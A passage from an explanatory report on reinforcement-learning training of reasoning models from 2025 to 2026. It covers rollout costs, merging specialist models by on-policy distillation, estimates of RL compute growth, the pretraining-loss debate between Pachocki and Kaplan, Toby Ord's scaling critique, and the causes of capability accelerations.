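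In the largest RL job in Microsoft's report, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips generated text and the other 768 updated the model. In a smaller software experiment, *PEARL* (2026) found that rollouts took 81.8% of the running time even though they had four times as many GPUs as training.

At each turn the model has to take account of everything that has happened so far. If it reprocessed the whole transcript each time, then over 200 turns of equal length it would process about 100 times the text in the final transcript. Microsoft's training system avoids most of this work by storing the calculations for earlier text, and it finds the ones it needs already stored 97% to 98% of the time.

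The containers cost money too. Amazon created 3.1 million of them for 122 training runs in two weeks. In a sample from two groups of runs, containers spent 74% to 91% of their lifetimes waiting for the model to choose its next action. The system keeps their processors and memory reserved during that time because the model may need the containers' files and running programs again.

Rollouts also vary greatly in length, which makes asynchronous training more useful. *WAR* (2026) cites a finding that the longest response in a batch can be tens of times longer than the median. On machine-learning engineering tasks, *Frontis-MA1* (2026) reports that asynchronous training cut the average step from 97.0 minutes to 50.8.

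The policy keeps changing while a long rollout runs, so the longest rollouts, usually on the hardest problems, become the most out of date. Microsoft lowered the learning rate for longer answers and discarded rollouts from a policy more than eight refreshes old. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that short rollouts also finish first at the start of a run, so a system that trains on whatever is ready would begin with a sample biased toward short ones. Its system therefore builds up a stock of rollouts before the first update. It also filters out rollouts spoiled by crashes, since a zero reward would penalise the policy for a system fault.

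### Specialists merged into one model

Xiaomi found that improving one skill often made others worse. So it used RL to train separate specialists in areas such as maths, programming and web search, and then taught their skills to a single model. DeepSeek did much the same for V4, fine-tuning a separate expert for each area and then training each one with GRPO (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

Both companies merge their specialists through on-policy distillation. In the distillation DeepSeek had used with R1, smaller models learned from text that R1 had written. Here the student writes its own answer, and a teacher for that subject scores every token:

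$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token the student chose, and both probabilities depend on the prompt and the text so far. Suppose the student gave its token a probability of 0.2. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is log 3, or +1.10, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −1.39.

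*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes this as a one-line change to GRPO, since only the advantage changes. The student gets feedback on every token, including the mistakes it actually makes, rather than only one reward at the end of a long rollout. It could learn only to imitate its teachers, so Xiaomi can add the ordinary reward for correct results.

Xiaomi compared the student with the best available teacher on 12 tests, including these five:

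| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student beat the best teacher on eight of the 12 tests. In creative writing, where the best teacher was the student itself before merging, it got worse. In web search, it closed only about a third of the gap. The method worked well overall, but these results don't support Xiaomi's claim that the student can "perfectly master" its teachers' expertise.

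*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and compared the teacher's and student's probabilities for every possible next token, not only the one the student chose. The American company Reflection also merged its experts by on-policy distillation, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Microsoft used a simpler method. It fine-tuned one model on rollouts from three specialist models: one for maths and science, one for software and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then ran a short final stage of RL, mainly to improve safety and style. Microsoft had to keep some maths, science and programming problems in that stage because the model's reasoning slowly deteriorated without them.

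Microsoft also fine-tuned newer pretrained models on rollouts from earlier RL runs, so that each new run could build on the progress already made. This complicates the base-model explanation, because some of the advantage of a stronger starting model may come from earlier RL.

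## How far the compute grew, and how much of the progress it explains

Leading companies rarely say how much compute their RL runs use, so the evidence for how much it has grown comes from a mix of published costs, a launch chart, an executive's remarks and outside estimates.

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every company was still spending little on RL. He said that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to raise their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. He knew at least his own company's budget, but these were round numbers in an essay about trade policy.

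DeepSeek spent just under $300,000 on R1, which fits that description. Before DeepSeek published this figure, the research group Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million, so even careful outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of three. In May 2025 Epoch AI wrote that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, as it apparently had from o1 to o3, it would catch up with the largest training runs within about a year. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was rising about fourfold a year.

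xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced two months later that it had got there. A chart at the launch of Grok 4 showed RL using about as much compute as pretraining, a claim that a comment in *tdko's Shortform* also recalls. The chart was part of a product launch and gave no absolute amounts. DeepSeek was still far from parity. In December 2025 it reported that post-training for its V3.2 model had cost more than 10% as much as pretraining, which is a lower bound and may include some work other than RL.

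SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimates that between early 2024 and late 2026, pretraining fell from 67% to 7% of the combined compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic, while post-training and RL rose from 5% to 55%.

| System or company | Date | RL compute as a share of pretraining compute | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 1.6% | OpenAI's paper |
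| OpenAI and Anthropic, all work | Early 2024 | 7%, with other post-training | SemiAnalysis's estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 5%, by cost | DeepSeek's costs and a press figure for the base model |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 100% | xAI's launch chart |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 10%, for all post-training | DeepSeek's report |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, all work | Late 2026 | 790%, with other post-training | SemiAnalysis's estimate |

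SemiAnalysis's percentages are shares of a company's compute, so they don't give the size of any single run. A company could bring RL to 55% with one enormous run or a thousand small experiments. The shares also don't show how much total compute grew, so pretraining's fall from 67% to 7% doesn't necessarily mean that anybody cut back on it. If the two companies' total compute grew tenfold over the period, pretraining would have stayed almost the same size, because 7% of ten is about the same as 67% of one, while RL and other post-training would have grown 110-fold.

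The RL compute used in a single training run has grown by several orders of magnitude since 2022. InstructGPT's RL took about 5 × 10²¹ operations, and Epoch AI has estimated that all of Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10²⁶. If half of that was RL, as xAI's chart suggests, Grok 4 used roughly 50,000 times as much RL compute as InstructGPT. The growth is less than 4,000-fold when measured from OpenAI Five, a far larger RL run than InstructGPT's. Both comparisons depend on xAI's chart and are between different companies. Within one company, the best public evidence shows only single tenfold increases, from o1 to o3 and from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

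### Models with nearly the same loss

The most direct evidence of what this spending achieved came from an argument about safety. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. Two weeks later Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), pointing out that loss is measured on the raw pretrained model and so doesn't depend on RL.

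To calculate the loss, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, then averages. A loss of 0.904 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with scores on Anthropic's index of general capability:

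| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models are almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, a larger conventional model, predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss, but score 130, 133 and 140. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to RL.

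The index is a version of one that Epoch AI developed. It assumes that each model has an ability $\theta$ and each test a difficulty $b$, and that the model's expected score is

$$\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function that turned differences into probabilities in reward models, and $a$ measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. With $a$ at 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty would score 50%, and a model one unit better would score 73%. Fitting the formula to many tests at once puts models on one scale even when they haven't all taken the same tests. Epoch AI sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 22 points is a big difference, roughly as large as the one between those two models.

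According to the reference notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version of the index uses hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, and covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data. Few tests link the internal data with the public data, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, and an OpenAI model's score may rest on a small part of the index.

Test-time compute is a more serious problem for the comparison. o1 and o3 write a long chain of thought before they answer and GPT-4o doesn't, so the 22 points combine the gains from RL with those from the extra thinking. But extra compute alone would not have brought GPT-4o to o3's level. Taking the most common of 64 answers had barely raised GPT-4o's score on AIME, so the later models seem to have learned through RL to use the extra tokens well.

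Neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor 3.6 had an extended thinking mode, which Anthropic introduced with 3.7. Long reasoning therefore can't easily explain the three-point post-training gain from 3.5 to 3.6. The seven-point gain from 3.6 to 3.7 may include the effect of thinking longer, depending on how Anthropic ran the tests.

Evaluation settings, including tools and the number of attempts, could also account for part of the differences. The released o3 scored 12 points higher on ARC Prize's puzzles when set to think for longer. Two models with equal loss may also have had different pretraining. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so a model trained on more mathematics could have the same loss but be a better starting point for RL. Companies also fine-tune models on worked solutions before or between RL stages, which raises scores but is not RL.

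Even with all this, a 22-point difference is hard to explain without a large contribution from RL and the longer thinking it made possible. The comparison can't show how much improvement a given amount of RL compute produces, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much each model received.

A study of open models is less dependent on a few chosen examples. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted

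$$\text{score} = k_0 - k_1 L + k_2 t$$

where $L$ is the base model's loss, $t$ is the release date, and the $k$s are fitted constants. The last constant, $k_2$, came out at 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index. Two models with equally good base models, released a year apart, would on average differ by 6.9 points. The best open models were improving by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that pace remained with the loss held fixed, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

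Besides RL, that half includes distillation from stronger models, better fine-tuning data, longer thinking and any improvement in pretraining that the loss doesn't capture. On the other hand, Ivanov included only reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the initial jump from conventional models to reasoning models, where RL probably contributed most. OpenAI's record before 2026 suggests a larger role for RL. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had hardly better loss than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and concludes that progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning.

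### Toby Ord's case against RL

Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, accepts that reasoning models are much better but doubts that more RL will keep producing such gains. One reason is that a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per rollout, far less than pretraining text of the same length. He estimates that an hour of RL gives a model between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as an hour of pretraining.

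Ord's 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* looks at results instead, starting from OpenAI's two graphs for o1. On Ord's reading, 100 times as much thinking raised the score on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking would take 100², or 10,000, times as much RL.

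Based on Jones's work on Hex and later estimates, Ord takes a 1,000-fold increase in test-time compute to be worth about as much as a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. The same step through RL would take 1,000², or a million, times the RL compute. By Ord's rough count, RL compute had already grown about a million-fold by October 2025, which at most doubled the total cost of training because RL had started so small. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total cost by close to a million, which no company can pay.

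The conclusion is very sensitive to the slopes, and Ord had to infer the scale of the compute axes because OpenAI left the numbers off. If the RL line were 70% as steep as the other instead of 50%, the factor of a million would fall to about 19,000, which is still far too expensive. The graphs also cover only one exam and one training method from 2024. Khatri and colleagues later found that changes to the algorithm could make RL more efficient and raise the performance it can reach, and newer environments give a model more to learn than AIME problems do.

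The information argument also has a weakness, because RL has achieved a lot with very little information. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts could supply at most 5.3 million bits about whether the answers were right. Those bits, about 660 kilobytes, were enough to add about 60 points to the model's AIME score. The base model already contained most of what it needed, so the rewards mainly had to select among things it could do. Counting bits may therefore be a poor guide to how much RL can draw out of a strong base model, though it may be a good guide to how much RL can teach from nothing.

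Ord also argues that RL makes reasoning models somewhat better at a fixed length of chain of thought, but that most of the improvement comes from letting them make good use of chains about 30 times longer. A model that needs 30 times as many tokens costs about 30 times as much to use.

However, how much of the progress to credit to RL and how much to longer chains of thought is partly a matter of definition. Meta's Llama 2 experiment produced a model that did not improve when it used more tokens. o1 did improve, and OpenAI's researchers credit RL for the backtracking that made its long chains of thought useful. If RL makes the extra tokens useful, the gains from them are due to both RL and the tokens. Ord's point is strongest as a forecast, because a company can't repeatedly lengthen chains of thought 30-fold without making answers too expensive.

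### A steep fall in loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives pretraining most of the credit, describing other methods as "mostly harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news (*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68.

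*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes measurements of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI published the data, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, analysed it two days later. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, or seven times as fast. That factor ranges from four to ten depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

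METR found no break in early 2026 in either Epoch AI's index or its own, though scores should have risen sharply if loss were a good measure of capability. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and Anthropic's index rose by 10 points. At that rate, a fall from 0.904 to 0.76 would add about 51 points, more than three years of progress at the pace of the reasoning era. Two models are too few to establish the rate, but it is clear enough that scores should rise as loss falls.

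Three METR researchers suggested an explanation in December, which Techkoll summarises. A model that gets better at using additional output tokens can score higher with almost no change in loss. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from better use of tokens until 2025, and more from pretraining in 2026, so the overall rate of progress could have stayed steady while its source changed. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and had reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual reports. It fits Kaplan's figures well, since o1 and o3 are the models that improved without better loss.

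Some of the fall in loss might also be an artefact. Ivanov reports Ord's objection that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on a sample of code without making them better at much else. In open models, Ivanov got almost the same result with code, web text and miscellaneous data, which weakens the objection but doesn't settle it for OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz raises another possibility, that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. That would affect comparisons with the oldest models more than the fall in 2026. Mowshowitz still thinks the acceleration is probably real.

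Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve too. METR, again as reported by Techkoll, thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies measure loss on different data, so only the slopes are comparable.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has a simple explanation for OpenAI's curve. For about two years OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining. In March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. OpenAI could then apply two years of ordinary improvements at once, on much larger computers than it had used before. On this account the steep line after February 2026 is mostly catching up, and extending it into the future would be a mistake.

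It would also explain how pretraining results could improve fastest in the same year that, by SemiAnalysis's estimates, pretraining fell to 7% of compute. A small share of a very large total can still be enough for a record pretraining run, especially if the methods have become more efficient. Likewise, RL's 55% share of compute doesn't show that RL produced 55% of the progress.

There may be no single correct percentage, because pretraining and RL increase each other's effect, as Shen and colleagues found with chess models. Suppose a weak base model scores 10 without RL and 15 with it, while a strong one scores 20 without RL and 50 with it. Together, the better base model and RL add 40 points, but the share credited to each depends on which is added first. If the base model is improved first, pretraining appears to add 10 points and RL 30. If RL is added first, it appears to add 5 points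 and pretraining 35.

Kaplan's comparison holds the loss nearly fixed, so it shows what RL and thinking add to a given base model. Pachocki is describing what RL builds on, so both can be right. Their companies also had reasons to stress different factors, since Kaplan was arguing against using loss as the sole basis for a limit. One of his objections was that a cap on loss would push companies towards RL.

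Pachocki also writes in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that a project called RLSlow produced the first results that made OpenAI's researchers confident they could scale the training of reasoning models. He dates those results to mid-2023, a few months before the early signs of success that Noam Brown recalls. Both accounts are from memory, but in both a result came before the large commitment, as the proposed cycle requires.

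In the same essay, Pachocki gives a different account of the algorithms, which he regards largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling." He says important algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute. In his account, OpenAI became convinced around 2017 that more compute brought better results, then looked for methods that could use it. This is close to the rival explanation that growing budgets drove the progress.

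### What caused the accelerations of 2024 and 2025

If large-scale RL sped up progress, capabilities should have started improving faster at about the time it arrived. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports such a speed-up, with the best score on its index rising by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards.

RL could have caused the acceleration even though its estimated start, April 2024, is five months before o1-preview. The estimate comes from fitting two straight lines that meet. If scores jump in September and then climb faster, the best meeting point can fall earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested other trend shapes on four measures of capability. For three of them, the best forecasts came from fitting separate lines to reasoning and conventional models. In those fits, reasoning models had a one-off jump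 followed by a trend two to three times as steep.

The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that give the model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Companies haven't concentrated their RL on such tasks, while the three measures that sped up draw heavily on maths and programming, where a program can check the answers. This pattern is to be expected if RL caused the acceleration, but the fourth measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could be hard to see. Epoch AI also cautions that heavier RL, more test-time compute and visible reasoning all arrived within a few months, so the trend can't separate their effects.

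Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025, and the cause of this second acceleration was also disputed. Many observers thought AI coding agents had started to speed up AI research. In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this explanation overlooks a similar, earlier acceleration at OpenAI. The acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI, whose models made up most of the frontier at the time. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, when its pace roughly doubled, much as OpenAI's had.

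Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and the industry never reached four times its old pace. nostalgebraist suggests that the second doubling may have had the same cause as the first, large-scale RL for reasoning, which Anthropic would have adopted later. Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 for anyone to credit them with that year's acceleration.

Similar effects can have different causes, though an argument that needs only one is attractive. The data are also sparse enough that "about double" covers a wide range. The Sonnet models are another difficulty for the argument. Claude 3.7 could already reason at length in February 2025, and Anthropic's index had risen 10 points in the eight months since Claude 3.5, with almost no change in loss. That is 15 points a year, before large-scale RL supposedly arrived at Anthropic. nostalgebraist could answer that Anthropic's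 early RL was small, as Amodei's remarks in January 2025 suggest, and that the company's pace changed only once the runs became large.

Part of Anthropic's acceleration may come from one unusually large model. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's progress in several ways, separating the Opus models from the larger Mythos. The points fit a substantial jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a trend about 1.63 times as steep as before. dprkay attributes the steeper trend to Anthropic's use of Mythos in its own research, and pretraining would presumably account for much of the jump. METR had argued against a jump alone as the explanation, but its argument does not rule out a jump combined with a moderate change of pace.

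Pretraining loss can help tell the explanations apart. If coding agents sped up research in general, the loss should have fallen faster as well, whereas more RL would have left it almost unchanged. Anthropic's loss did fall somewhat faster in 2026, which slightly favours the coding-agent explanation, though bigger computers would have the same effect. The timing of Anthropic's RL spending would be better evidence, but SemiAnalysis's estimate combines Anthropic with OpenAI, so it can't show whether Anthropic's RL grew sharply just before its models began to improve faster.
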